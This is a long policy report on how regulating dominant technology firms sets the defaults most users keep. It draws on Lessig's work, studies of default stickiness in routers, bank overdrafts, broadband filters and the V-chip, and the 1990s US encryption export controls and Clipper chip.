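# How rules on leading technology firms shape what most users get by default

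## The argument and its terms

Governments often write rules for the few firms that dominate a technology, such as the makers of the main web browsers, phone operating systems or AI models. Such a rule might require a parental control or testing before release, or restrict an encryption feature. The usual objection is that anyone who wants the forbidden version badly enough can alter the product, buy from a small foreign supplier or build a substitute, so the rule burdens the firms that obey it without stopping determined users.

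The argument is that most people never try to get around rules on leading technology firms. They use whatever came with their phone or job and keep its default settings, so a rule on a few suppliers determines what a very large number of people get without choosing. If much of the harm comes from what those people use, the rule can do a lot of good even if every determined person gets around it. A stronger version of the argument is that changing defaults is the main effect of such rules, and that this effect can outlast the rules themselves. Whether it is the main effect is debatable, because the same rules can also delay a capability, give the government information or contain dangers inside the firm, and for some rules one of those is the better justification.

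In this report, a *default* is what a user gets by doing nothing. It may be a setting, a built-in feature or the product itself, so the browser that comes with a computer and that browser's cookie setting are both defaults. A *leading firm* supplies a large share of users or sets the technical frontier. Many firms do both, but a laboratory could have the most capable AI model and few customers, and the argument from defaults depends on a firm having many customers. A *follower* offers a similar product later, and the rule may not cover it. A *determined user* is willing to spend effort or money, or take risks, to avoid a safeguard. A *bypass* is any way of avoiding a safeguard, either by altering the product or by using another.

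### What a rule can demand of a product

A *required option* must be present but stays off until the user turns it on, like a television channel lock that a parent has to set. A *required default* must be on unless the user turns it off, like a volume cap on a music player that the owner can lift. The strictest rules require a feature that the user cannot remove by any ordinary means, like the one that stops a microwave oven from running with its door open.

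If most people keep the settings they get, a feature that the law requires to be on by default will be used more than one that it requires only as an option. In *The Law of the Horse*, the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig (1999) sketched a law of the second kind. Browser makers would have to include a "kids-mode" that signaled to websites that the user was a minor, with a password guarding the ordinary mode. A site that received the signal would have to block material harmful to minors and stop collecting identifying data. Lessig thought the law would be easy to enforce, since two companies then made 90 percent of browsers and were "too prominent to hide". Binding those two companies would have made the protection available to nearly everybody, but a browser would send no signal until a parent switched the mode on, and Lessig claimed an effect only in homes where parents wanted one.

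In *How Can Governments Regulate Default Settings to Unlock User-Friendly Features*, Tech Policy Press divides current regulation of online platforms into "mandatory defaults", which require platforms to switch certain features on from the start, and rules that make settings easier to change. The two can conflict, because a simple menu that helps people find a protective option also helps them leave a protective default. Regulators can adjust how hard a default is to leave. In contract law, a default so hard to leave that it is almost binding is called "quasi-mandatory", and *Regulating Opt-Out* treats such defaults as a middle case between rules that people may contract around and rules that they may not.

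### The five premises

The argument from defaults needs five things to be true.

1. The bound firms supply most users. If they do not, the rule sets a default for a minority while everyone else gets a product from outside it. The same failure can come later, if users drift to suppliers that the rule does not cover.
2. The rule changes the product, and not only the firm's paperwork. A firm can appoint a compliance officer, publish a policy and ship exactly what it would have shipped anyway. Users then receive nothing different.
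3. Most users keep what they receive. If they don't, the default is only a starting point, and the rule costs people a few clicks.
4. Enough of the harm comes from those users. If it comes from a determined few, a rule can reach 99 percent of people and miss nearly all the damage.
5. The effect lasts. If it does not, the rule buys a spell of protection, perhaps a valuable one, and then things go back to how they would have been.

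Leaving duration aside, the premises multiply. Let *h* be the share of all harm that comes from people who make no special effort to avoid safeguards, *s* the share of that harm that passes through the bound firms' products, *k* the share of those users who keep the safeguard, and *e* the fraction of harm it prevents among those who keep it. Then

share of all harm prevented = *h* × *s* × *k* × *e*

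With invented figures of 0.6 for *h*, 0.8 for *s*, 0.9 for *k* and 0.5 for *e*, the rule prevents about 22 percent of the harm. That is far from complete, but it would be a good result for many harms. If *h* is only 0.05 and the other figures stay the same, the rule prevents less than 2 percent. A rule therefore does little against a harm that a few committed people cause, even with large market shares and passive customers. A rule that alters only paperwork sets *e* to zero and prevents none of the harm, whatever the other values are.

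This arithmetic can make the rule look more effective than it is, because it treats people who drop a safeguard as no different from those who keep it. In *When Nudges Fail*, the law professor Lauren Willis examined an American default on overdraft coverage for bank accounts and warned that the people who opt out may be those who would have gained most from keeping the default. Firms can also work to undo a default that costs them money. Willis (2014) expected too many users to keep a default that permits online tracking and too few to keep one that forbids it. So *k* depends partly on what the firm wants, and a high average can hide the loss of the users the rule was meant to protect.

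### Where the idea comes from

Lessig worked out most of the argument between 1998 and 2006, against a then common belief that governments could not regulate the internet. *The Laws of Cyberspace* (Lessig, 1998), a talk given in Taipei, named four constraints on behaviour: law, social norms, markets and "architecture", meaning the physical world as people find it. Online, the equivalent of architecture is code, the software and hardware that determine what a person can do there. Most people don't choose whether to obey code. Lessig allowed that hackers might, "but hackers are special", so he was already distinguishing ordinary users from determined ones. He also argued that because the United States was the largest market for internet products, no product could hope to succeed without succeeding there, and standards imposed on products in America would become standards for the world.

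Lessig meant much of this as a warning. The talk describes an internet moving from freedom towards control, with the American government's help. Someone who now cites him in favour of binding leading firms uses the mechanism he described but leaves out his worry about control.

The mechanism is indirect regulation, which *The Law of the Horse* explains using smoking as an example. A government can ban cigarettes, tax them, pay for advertisements against them, or make manufacturers reduce the nicotine. The last option changes the product, so everyone who buys ordinary cigarettes gets less addictive ones without choosing them.

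In *Code version 2.0*, Lessig (2006) directly answers the objection about determined users. He was discussing whether governments could push people towards carrying digital identification online, and critics said that individuals would always find ways round it. Lessig agreed, but said this proved very little, because control can be effective without being perfect: "Locks can be picked, but that does not mean locks are useless." For him, the test was whether a government could supply enough incentives to make traceable behaviour the default. He compared the public to cows behind a wire fence, and thought small controls would be enough if they were enforced consistently.

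His historical evidence came from encryption, where American rules did little to stop skilled individuals but, on his account, restrained companies such as Netscape and IBM. The government's attempt to popularise its own encryption device, the Clipper chip, failed because most people rejected it.

The passage about locks is an answer to the claim that an imperfect rule is useless, but it does not show how much any given rule achieves. The comparison is also weak because a burglar who picks one lock leaves the neighbours' locks intact, while someone who defeats a software restriction can post the method, or a tool that applies it, for people with no skill to use. Where that happens, the difference between ordinary and determined users no longer helps the rule work.

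Lessig himself identified another limit, which is that open code is much harder for governments to regulate than closed code. He argued that they can regulate closed code because an identifiable company controls it and its customers can do little but accept what the company ships, while anyone may inspect and rewrite open code. He recalled that in 1996 French officials wanted Netscape to weaken SSL, a protocol for secure transactions on the web, so that they could read the traffic. According to Lessig, even a willing Netscape could not have delivered this, because others could write a replacement module for its open-source browser and users would prefer the replacement. He likewise argued that volunteers would keep file-sharing networks running even if the recording industry closed every company in the business.

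Lessig thought that open code limits regulation but does not defeat it altogether. Most users of Firefox, an open-source browser, were as unable to rewrite it as they were to rewrite Microsoft Word, so they relied on a community of developers to do it for them. Those developers would remove only what they objected to. Lessig expected them to strip out a government's spying tool but leave virus protection and spam filters alone. In AI, closed models, which people reach only through a developer's or a partner's service, compete with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. By the same reasoning, whether a safeguard survives in the open versions depends a good deal on how many people resent it.

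Jay Kesan and Rajiv Shah addressed the practical question of what the settings should be, which Lessig had left rather open. Shah and Kesan (2002), in *Governance Characteristics of "Code"*, treated defaults, along with transparency and standards, as features through which code governs. In *Policy through software defaults* (2006), Shah and Kesan observed that policymakers were turning to software to protect privacy, free speech and intellectual property, and that anyone who does this has to decide how to set it. They drew on computer science and behavioural economics to answer that question, and Kesan and Shah (2006), in *Setting Software Defaults*, added law. This work made the default something for policymakers to choose deliberately. The approach relies on people keeping defaults, and the evidence that they do is very uneven in strength.

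### Why software is different from law

In *Regulation by Software*, James Grimmelmann (2005) argued that Lessig was too quick to classify software as architecture. Like a wall, software is automated, so it works without anyone deciding each case, and immediate, so it prevents an act instead of punishing it afterwards. But software is also much more plastic than a wall, because programmers can build almost any rule they can state precisely, with as many exceptions as they like.

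People can ignore a law for years. Neighbours settle their quarrels without knowing what the law says, and no court intervenes until one of them complains. Users can't ignore a restriction built into software. Grimmelmann's example was Microsoft Office XP, whose activation feature tied a copy to one computer, so an owner willing to ignore the licence still could not make a working copy for a friend. The effect of a rule on users therefore depends heavily on whether it changes the product. A duty on a firm is ordinary law, which the firm may stretch, contest or forget, but once the firm builds that duty into its product, the restriction applies to every user at every use.

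Many users will not notice that someone chose the default. Grimmelmann pointed to streaming players that gave people no way to save a recording. The omission was deliberate and usually served copyright holders, but users could easily think it was unavoidable. People don't look for a setting they don't know could exist. This strengthens the default, and it also makes a bad default harder to contest, which troubled both Lessig and Grimmelmann.

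Plasticity also helps users who want to get around a program's restrictions. Grimmelmann wrote that determined users can often copy or rebuild a program and delete the restriction they dislike. In the 1980s, hackers stripped the copy protection from commercial software to show off. Determined users can also automate an attack and try it on millions of machines.

Part of his account is out of date. He held that software applies fixed rules with no discretion, and that computers could not keep up a conversation with their users. AI models do converse, and a safeguard trained into a model is more like a tendency than a fixed rule. A user can sometimes get past it through wording alone. For AI, then, "a feature that the user cannot remove" more often describes what developers aim for than what they achieve.

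### Other reasons to bind leading firms

The most obvious rival explanation of what these rules do is that they cause delay. If only the leading firms can build something, a rule on them postpones its arrival everywhere until a follower catches up. The benefit is the extra time, which depends little on the habits of ordinary users. Even a short delay may be valuable if other people use it to prepare.

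A rule may also exist to inform the government. Officials can use test results or accident reports to act elsewhere, even if the product never changes. The argument from defaults fails when a rule produces only paperwork, but producing that paperwork is the purpose of this kind of rule.

Other dangers arise inside the firm, such as theft of a design, misuse by an employee, an accident during development, or a system capable of serious damage before anyone outside has used it. A duty to secure the premises could therefore be worth its cost even if the product has no customers.

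The claim that defaults are the main effect is therefore a comparison, and evidence that people kept a setting cannot settle it. The effect on ordinary users has to outweigh the value of the delay, whatever officials learned from the rule, and any accidents it prevented, and these have no common unit. A single rule can also work in several ways at once. When American restrictions discouraged companies from building strong encryption into their software, they held back a capability and left ordinary customers with weaker products. The two explanations lead to different predictions about what happens after a government lifts the restriction. Ordinary products should catch up fairly soon if only delay mattered, whereas the weaker versions should stay in use for years if defaults persist.

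## When people keep what they are given and when they leave it

The argument from defaults depends on most users keeping what they are given. They usually do, for several reasons, but a firm that dislikes a default can often remove those reasons.

### Why people stay

The most obvious reason people keep a default is that changing it takes effort, and someone who expects little from the change won't spend even a minute on it. People act on the effort they expect, which may be wrong. Willis gives the example of a computer novice who assumes that installing another browser will be slow and difficult, when it is quick and almost automatic. Other people don't know they can change anything, and some try and fail. In a test at Carnegie Mellon University that Willis describes, researchers watched well-educated people who worried about online privacy try to opt out of tracking. None of them opted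 out as fully as they wanted, though most thought they had. Some had switched on a browser's "Tracking Protection" without realising that they also had to list the websites it should block.

People also treat a default as advice. They assume that someone who knows more than they do chose it, or that most other people want it. They are less likely to keep it when they distrust whoever set it.

Loss aversion also makes people more likely to keep the default. People give more weight to a loss than to an equal gain, and they tend to measure both from the default, so switching feels like giving up what the default includes. They also blame themselves more for a bad result if it came from a change they made than if it came from doing nothing.

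Finally, many people are indifferent or torn. Someone with no strong view about a setting has no reason to change it, and someone who feels both a duty to donate organs and distress at the idea may put off the decision for years.

Jeffrey Brown and colleagues asked American employees why they had stayed in a default retirement plan. According to Willis, 38 percent had never got round to choosing, 28 percent lacked information about the options, 20 percent believed their employer had endorsed the default, and 19 percent did not know they could leave. Few of these answers amount to a preference for the plan. When a high share of people stay with a default, it is therefore easy to predict what most of them will receive, but their staying is poor evidence that they want it.

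The effect of a default can disappear when its causes are absent. Willis reports an experiment by Julie Agnew and colleagues in which leaving the default was free, easy and obvious. The subjects had to decide on the spot, had not lived with the default beforehand, and had no reason to take it as advice. The default made little or no difference to what they chose. A default's effect therefore depends on the circumstances in which people encounter it, and the firm often designs those circumstances.

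### How large the effect is

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. Each set compared people who got an option unless they declined it with people who had to ask for it. The pooled difference, measured as Cohen's *d*, was 0.68, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.83. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. In the 38 sets that recorded a yes-or-no choice, making an option the default raised its take-up by an average of 27 percentage points.

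The 58 results varied a great deal, and chance explained very little of the variation. Forty-six were positive and statistically significant, ten showed no significant effect, and in two the default significantly reduced take-up. Effects were larger for consumer purchases and seemed smaller for environmental choices. Two trained raters also judged how far each study's design made the default look like a recommendation, the status quo, or the easier option. Defaults that looked like a recommendation or the status quo had larger effects, while looking easier made no measurable difference. This is weak evidence against effort as a cause, because few of the studies varied how hard it was to leave the default. Governments do vary this. Chile, for example, at one point replaced a tick-box for refusing organ donation with a notarised statement.

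Researchers have disputed averages like this one. Mertens and colleagues analyzed nudges in general, meaning measures that steer people without removing options, and estimated a pooled effect of 0.43. In *Left-truncated effects and overestimated meta-analytic means*, Bakdash and Marusich argued that this figure was probably inflated because weak results had gone unpublished. Another team's correction reduced it to 0.04, although Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) disputes the use of a corrected average as the main finding.

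The same worry has less force for defaults, which are only one kind of nudge. When Jachimowicz and colleagues tested for missing studies, their estimate rose to 0.80, though they advised caution about these tests because the results varied so much. An objection from the research-methods blog Data Colada is harder to answer, namely that an average over very different nudge studies means little, whether or not it is corrected. The same could be said of an average that mixes organ donation with shopping, so a legislator interested in a browser setting should look for evidence about software.

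The measured effect of a default also depends on what it is compared with. White (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, describes an experiment in which 82 percent of people agreed to donate their organs when donation was the default, 79 percent when they had to choose with no default, and 42 percent when not donating was the default. Nearly the whole gap came from the default of not donating, which held back people who would have agreed if asked. In a case like that, asking everyone to choose would achieve almost as much as a favourable default.

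### Wi-Fi routers

The best early evidence about software comes from home wireless routers. In the mid-2000s, makers shipped many of them with encryption off and passwords that anyone could look up. The press and the instruction manuals urged owners to change these settings. In *Software Defaults as De Facto Regulation*, Rajiv Shah and Christian Sandvig studied whether owners did.

Shah and Sandvig used WifiMaps.com, a public database with information on about 400,000 routers, collected over four years. They also surveyed 1,996 routers themselves in parts of three Chicago census tracts, which they picked for their contrast in income and education. A router broadcasts information that identifies its manufacturer, so they could list the factory settings of particular brands and models and check which routers still had them. This let them record what owners had done without relying on anyone's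 memory.

When a manufacturer set a default, between 96 and 99 percent of users kept it, whereas between 28 and 57 percent changed the same settings themselves when experts urged them to. On the most popular brand, only half of users had changed any default.

These figures support the argument from defaults, but they also show that advice led a sizeable minority of people to change their settings and, for some settings, more than half. Nearly everyone had the safe setting when it was the default, but when the default was unsafe, between two-fifths and three-quarters of people left it unchanged despite the campaign. However, people who bought different brands may have differed in other ways. Shah and Sandvig also saw signs that people in areas with lower incomes and less education changed defaults less often, but did not consider the data conclusive.

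Another survey from the same period found no such pattern. For *Predictors of Home-Based Wireless Security* (2006), Hottell, Carter and Deniszczuk drove through the neighbourhoods of a small American college town with laptops and recorded 2,443 home access points. They counted a network as secure if it used any encryption. Income, education and housing density did not predict which neighbourhoods had secure networks. But the survey covered only 59 neighbourhoods, many of them full of students, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

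The model of router made a large difference, however. Hottell and colleagues identified 340 routers made by 2Wire, which came with a set-up program that walked the owner through a secure configuration, and 97 percent of them were secure. Of 57 Linksys routers that owners could secure by pressing two buttons, 88 percent were secure. Of the rest, 55 percent were. 2Wire owners still had to go through the set-up, so good guidance partly explains their result. The manufacturer's design mattered more than anything the researchers could measure about the neighbourhood.

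More recent evidence supports the same conclusion but is weaker. *Understanding Home Router Configuration Habits & Attitudes* (Ye, de Carné de Carnavalet and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 392 people, most of them in China, and estimates that 91 percent of the router owners among them ran default settings. The researchers recruited the sample starting from their own contacts, and the estimate assumes that technicians leave the defaults alone. It is also hard to reconcile with their finding that most respondents had changed their Wi-Fi password, including more than half of those who had not set up the router themselves. People apparently change the one setting they understand and leave the others. Even among respondents with a background in information technology, about a third accepted most defaults because they wanted to start using the equipment, and meant to come back to the settings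 later if necessary.

### Features that wait for the user

With the routers, a safe default did better than advice. A required option relies on users to act, much as advice does.

In the United States, every new television with a screen of 13 inches or more had to contain a V-chip from January 2000. The chip reads a rating broadcast with each programme and blocks the ratings a parent has ruled out. It does nothing until a parent programs it, and few families received any protection from it, even though the law had put it in most homes. In 2004 the Kaiser Family Foundation, a health research charity, reported in *Parents, Media and Public Policy* that 15 percent of American parents had used the V-chip. Another 20 percent knew they had one but had never used it, and 39 percent had bought a television since 2000 but did not think it contained one. In a 2003 study by the Annenberg Public Policy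 Center at the University of Pennsylvania, only 27 percent of mothers could work out how to program it.

British broadband filters allow a closer comparison, because one company changed its approach while selling the same product. In 2013 the government persuaded the four largest providers to offer a household filter that blocks pornography and other adult material. New customers had to say whether they wanted it. Ofcom, the communications regulator, reported in July 2014 that 8 percent of new customers had taken the filter at Sky, 5 percent at BT and 4 percent at Virgin Media. TalkTalk, which had introduced its filter earlier, had reached 36 percent.

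In January 2015 Sky began turning the filter on for customers who had not made a choice, though they could turn it off. By that December, Ofcom put take-up at between 30 and 40 percent at Sky, compared with 6 percent at BT, which asked customers to choose. Still, most Sky homes had no filter, because the customers had either declined it or switched it off. Adults notice a filter whenever it blocks a page they want to see, which gives them a reason to change the setting. A router's encryption doesn't interrupt its owner in this way. The share of people who keep a default they never notice is therefore a poor guide to how many will keep one that gets in their way.

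Companies use the same effect to sell things. According to Willis, 44 percent of American telephone customers bought a wire-maintenance plan when they had to ask for it, and over 80 percent did when it came with the service unless they refused. Google paid its partners $26.3 billion in 2021, mostly to be the default search engine in browsers and on phones. In *United States v. Google*, an antitrust case about those payments, Judge Amit Mehta found in 2024 that Microsoft's Bing had about 80 percent of searches on Edge, the Microsoft browser where it is the default. Bing's share of all American searches was only around 6 percent.

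The gap between those two shares overstates the effect of the default. Many people who dislike Microsoft's choices install Google's Chrome browser, so those who stay on Edge are more likely to keep what they are given or to like Microsoft's products. Still, most Edge users did not switch to Google, even though it is the best-known search engine in the world and switching takes only a few clicks.

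### How banks emptied a default

In nearly all these cases, the firm that set the default either wanted people to keep it or did not much care. Willis's study of bank overdrafts shows what can happen when the firm wants people to give it up.

American banks used to let customers overdraw their accounts at a cash machine or with a debit card, and then charged them for it. In a sample of banks from 2006, the median debit card overdraft was about $20 and the median fee was $27. For a customer who repaid within a week, Willis worked out the equivalent yearly interest rate:

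(27 ÷ 20) × (365 ÷ 7) × 100 ≈ 7,039 percent

Three-quarters of customers never overdrew, while the 14 percent who overdrew five or more times a year paid over 90 percent of the fees.

Since 2010, a federal rule has barred banks from charging for these overdrafts unless the customer has agreed to the cover. A customer who does nothing has no cover, and the bank declines the payment. The regulators expected most people to stay without cover, and cited research on employers that enrol staff in a pension automatically. They also expected banks to resist, so they required customers to take an active step to get the cover, and required banks to offer the same account terms to those who refused it. Before a customer agreed, the bank also had to provide a separate notice describing the fees.

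Banks concentrated on the customers who paid them the most. By November 2010, one large bank had persuaded 53 percent of those who used to overdraw ten or more times a year to take the cover, but only 21 percent of those who used to overdraw fewer than four times. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the American regulator for household finance, found a similar pattern at a small group of large banks. At the end of 2010, 15 percent of all their accounts had left the default, compared with 45 percent of the heaviest overdrafters. The share of heavy overdrafters reached 66 percent at the banks where the most customers had left the default.

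At these large banks, the share of users who kept the safeguard, *k*, was 0.85 when measured by accounts. It was 0.55 among the people who had been paying most of the fees, and 0.34 at the banks where the most users left the safeguard.

The banks reversed each of the causes that normally keep people with a default. They made leaving easy, with stamped reply cards and a button on the cash machine, and they made staying tiresome. Customers who had not agreed got calls and emails, and some had to get past a screen asking them to decide before they could reach their online account. New customers had to tick one box or the other, so the default became a forced choice for them. To use loss aversion against the default, one bank urged people to "STAY PROTECTED", as if the new legal default were taking something away. Banks also openly recommended the cover, so customers had less reason to read the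 default as advice.

Survey answers suggest that heavy overdrafters did not have a strong and considered wish for overdraft cover. Willis cites a 2012 survey in which over 75 percent of people who had overdrawn in the previous year said they would rather have a card payment declined than pay a $35 fee. Ninety percent of those who had paid a fee said they had overdrawn by mistake. However, people do not always act as they say they would in surveys.

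More than half of the heaviest overdrafters at the large banks were still without the cover at the end of 2010, so Willis is a little too harsh in concluding that the default dramatically failed to protect frequent overdrafters. She also cites an estimate that banks' overdraft revenue fell by less than 15 percent. This probably understates the effect on card and cash machine fees, because it includes fees on cheques and regular payments, which the rule did not touch. But the results got worse with time. By 2012 some large banks were signing up over half of their new customers, and community banks that offered the cover reported a sign-up rate of 60 percent across all accounts.

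### Four conditions under which defaults fail

From the contrast between overdrafts and pensions, Willis draws four conditions under which a default that the law sets will not hold:

1. A motivated firm opposes it.
2. That firm has access to the customer.
3. Customers find the decision confusing.
4. Customers are unsure what they want.

She uses them to describe the cases where defaults fail, and does not say that any one of them is enough. Two of them, confusion and uncertainty, are surprising because they normally make defaults stronger. A confused person with no firm opinion tends to keep the default if nobody intervenes. But the same person is easy to persuade, so confusion helps a hostile firm that can reach its customers. The first two conditions therefore largely determine whether confusion and uncertainty strengthen or weaken a default.

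Access to users matters as much as motive. A company that loses money from a default but never deals with users has no good moment to persuade them to change it. A bank has one whenever a customer logs in or withdraws cash, and a phone or browser maker has one whenever someone turns on the phone or opens the browser.

### Leaving without understanding

Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2020) argue in *Rethinking Nudge* that people can leave a default without knowing enough to decide well. They say this often contradicts the common view that those who stay are passive and those who leave know what they are doing. They separate the effort of making a change, which they call its mechanical cost, from the effort of learning enough to decide well. People stay in a default when the change itself takes a lot of effort, but if learning is the hard part, they may simply remain uninformed and can still switch.

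Suppose, using invented figures, that a bank customer believes overdraft cover is worth $30 a year to her, when it will actually cost her $150 more than it is worth. To discover this, she would have to study the bank's fees and her own past statements. She thinks she already knows the answer, so she skips the research and agrees to the cover with one click. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar call this "uninformed opt-out". If agreeing had required a visit to a branch and a signed form, she might have stayed without cover, but she would not have understood it any better.

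They find the same behaviour in retirement saving, the usual example of defaults working well. About 60 percent of employees left a default of contributing nothing, and a similar share left a default of contributing 3 percent of their pay. Few of them knew enough about their future income and needs to make a good decision. These figures are consistent with the evidence that automatic enrolment raises participation, because an employee can reject the 3 percent rate and stay in the plan. But they show that many people can leave even a well-known default over time, even when no firm is pushing them to.

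Not everyone who drops a safeguard should count as a determined user whom no default rule could have stopped. The bank customer who clicked "agree" on a screen spent no money and took no trouble, and the rule was meant for people like her. If many ordinary users leave the default this way, it has failed to do its job.

Regulators can respond by making it harder to leave the default. That keeps more uninformed people on it, but it also burdens people who have a good reason to leave. Making information easier to get would help without that drawback, but the firm usually controls much of what customers see when they choose.

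### A test for any default

For any default, it is useful to ask whether the firm that controls it wants users to keep it. *Why Not Privacy by Default?* (Willis 2014) treats essentially this as the deciding factor for online tracking settings, and it fits the cases here. Employers and pension providers generally gain when staff stay in the plan, and Google pays for its preset position because it wants people to keep it. Banks, by contrast, earned money from every heavy overdrafter who left the default.

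How much more a firm earns from users who leave a default than from those who stay is a better guide than its public statements to whether it will push people to leave. It helps to estimate this separately for the users who suffer most of the harm. Banks had little to gain from persuading the average customer, who never overdrew, but enough to gain from frequent overdrafters to justify phoning them. It also matters which company controls the screen where people decide, since its interests may differ from those of the company the rule names.

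If the firm is indifferent, most people will probably keep the default out of inertia, as they did with routers, unless the safeguard keeps interrupting them. If the firm wants users to leave and can easily reach them, the rates at which people kept pension or router defaults are a poor guide to how many will stay. Willis doubts that stricter rules on how people opt out would be enough, partly because American protections for commercial speech limit what the law can stop a firm from telling its customers. She thinks such a default also needs substantive regulation. For overdrafts, that could mean capping the fee, so that the bank would gain much less from talking customers out of the default.

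## American controls on encryption in the 1990s and what they left behind

In the 1990s, American officials hoped most people would by default use encryption that the police could open, or encryption weak enough for intelligence agencies to break. Neither companies nor customers had much reason to like such a default. One official argued in print that it hardly mattered if determined users avoided it.

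Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a string of bits, can read it. Anyone else can try every possible key, and each extra bit doubles the number to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many, and a 128-bit key has far too many for any computer to search.

### The Clipper chip

The Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip in April 1993 and adopted it as a federal standard in February 1994. According to Abelson, Fischer and Costello's *Clipper (The Escrowed Encryption Standard)* (2005), the National Security Agency (NSA), America's signals intelligence agency, designed the chip for telephones. It would encrypt calls, but the government would hold copies of the keys, an arrangement known as key escrow.

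Each Clipper chip had its own permanent key. The government split a copy of that key into two parts and gave them to two federal agencies, so neither could use it alone. When two people with Clipper phones spoke, the phones agreed on a new key for the call. The chip also sent a block of data containing the call key, locked with the chip's permanent key. Police with a warrant could collect the two parts, unlock the block and listen to the call. Nobody had to buy a Clipper phone, but officials hoped large government orders would make the phones common and lead others to buy them.

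Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief counsel, defended the plan in *Wired* magazine in 1994. He said the police should worry about a world in which any $80 phone had an "encrypt" button that worked with everyone else's, and every fax machine and modem encrypted automatically, because criminals would then be safe from the police "without lifting a finger". He argued that if banks, corporations and government agencies bought escrowed equipment instead, criminals would still have to build their own systems, which would not work with the ones most of society used.

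Baker was applying the argument from defaults to criminals. He assumed that most of them buy the same phones as everyone else and do not seek out encryption. The police would therefore lose little if a few experts escaped, compared with what they would lose if every phone protected its owner automatically. His point about compatibility strengthens the case, because an encrypted phone is useful only if the person at the other end has a compatible one.

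Critics replied that the criminals who mattered most could give everyone in the gang the same device. They could also encrypt a message with their own software before it reached the Clipper chip, so police who unlocked the outer layer would find another underneath. Law-abiding people would be left relying on the escrowed version and would suffer if anyone stole or misused the stored keys. Godwin (1994), a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, wrote in his column *A Chip Over My Shoulder* that the government was disturbed by the prospect of powerful encryption "in individual hands". He thought it unclear whether the government's arguments were valid.

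Clipper never became common enough to show who was right about criminals. It made phones more expensive, and the NSA kept the encryption method secret, so buyers had to take its quality on trust. Foreign customers had no reason to want a phone whose keys the American government held. In 1994 Matt Blaze of Bell Labs found a way to make a Clipper phone encrypt a call while defeating the escrow. By that July, according to Abelson and colleagues, the administration was already backing away from the chip in favour of key escrow in software. In *It Came From Planet Clipper*, Froomkin (1996) called the chip "late, unlamented" and then discussed the software plan, which offered companies easier exports if an approved party held the keys.

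The FBI concluded in 1993 that Clipper could succeed only if the government outlawed the alternatives, according to documents obtained in 1995 by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group. Throughout 1994 the administration had assured people that it had no plans to do this. Baker's argument depended on people getting escrowed encryption by default, but Clipper was an expensive extra that they had to choose.

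### Weak keys for export

Export controls gave officials legal power over products that people already wanted. The law classed most encryption software as a munition, and a company needed the State Department's approval to send it abroad. From 1992, mass-market software could take a quicker route. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study requested by Congress, lists the conditions. The software could encrypt data with keys of at most 40 bits and exchange those keys using a public key of at most 512 bits. Public keys work differently and have to be much longer, but 512 bits was already short for one. The software also had to prevent users from changing either limit, which made these limits stricter than defaults.

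The committee could find no analytical basis for the 40-bit figure and thought it was probably a political compromise. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher at the French computing institute INRIA, broke a 40-bit message from Netscape's browser in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. The following January an MIT undergraduate did the same in eight days with a single $83,000 machine. That machine could have tried every 40-bit key in about 15 days, but would have needed up to 2,750 years to find a 56-bit key.

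Strong encryption was meanwhile available for free. In 1991, the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a program for encrypting email and files, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996. Supporters legally exported the program's source code as a printed book, which volunteers in Europe scanned back into computers.

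The controls did not keep strong encryption from determined users, but PGP was too difficult for most other people. In a study published in 1999, Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar gave twelve people 90 minutes to sign and encrypt an email with PGP, and only a third succeeded.

### What the controls did to ordinary products

Baker also denied in his *Wired* article that the export controls affected Americans. He wrote that the controls did not limit what Americans could buy or force companies to "dumb down" their American products, and that software firms already made different versions for different countries.

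Export controls did not limit the encryption sold within the United States, but the National Research Council found that American products had become weaker all the same. Netscape sold a boxed browser in the United States that could use 128-bit keys. It also gave away a version over the internet, which had export-strength encryption because foreigners could download it. Many more Americans used the free version because it was much easier to get. Microsoft was shipping Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module. American customers could replace it with a stronger one, but the council's committee expected that many would not.

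Writing the second version was fairly cheap, but marketing, manufacturing and supporting two products cost much more. American technology companies made about half their sales abroad, so a single exportable version often made sense. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, most companies wanted to avoid the cost of two versions, so the administration deliberately used export rules to influence what was available at home, where it had no power to set limits.

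Some software distributors removed more encryption than the law required. Kerberos, a program for checking users' identities, could encrypt messages as a secondary feature. Most sites that distributed it stripped out all the encryption code to be safe, although the government wanted identity checks to remain exportable. One company told the committee that it had removed every cryptographic feature from a product, including some that the law allowed.

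The committee also concluded that the controls had a "nontrivial impact" in slowing the use of encryption around the world. More than half of all information technology sales came from the United States, and the controls clearly held back American sales of encryption abroad. Very few foreign companies offered general-purpose software with built-in encryption, and when the Commerce Department and the NSA looked for some, they found none. The committee guessed that hundreds of thousands of people had the skill to download separate encryption programs, but these were less convenient, so people used them less.

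The committee was more cautious about how much of the low use of encryption abroad was due to the controls. Few people used encryption in the United States either, where no law prevented it, so lack of interest must explain part of the low use abroad. The committee thought the cause was probably a mixture of the controls and lack of interest. It also pointed out that the major powers tended to make their own encryption, and that some foreign targets of American intelligence already had systems that were unbreakable in practice.

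Senior officials told the committee that they expected to lose this contest eventually and wanted to delay the loss. Strong encryption already existed and anyone could download it, so the main thing the controls could delay was its arrival as a default in the products most people used.

### Counting the foreign products

Opponents of the controls often counted foreign encryption products. Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, had found 656 by December 1997. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) raised the count to 805, made in 35 countries, and found that at least 167 used strong methods such as Triple DES. An industry group that campaigned against the controls paid for part of this work. The researchers relied mostly on web searches and appeals to mailing lists, so they probably missed some products. *A Worldwide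 Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) repeated the count when the debate revived, and found 546 products from outside the United States.

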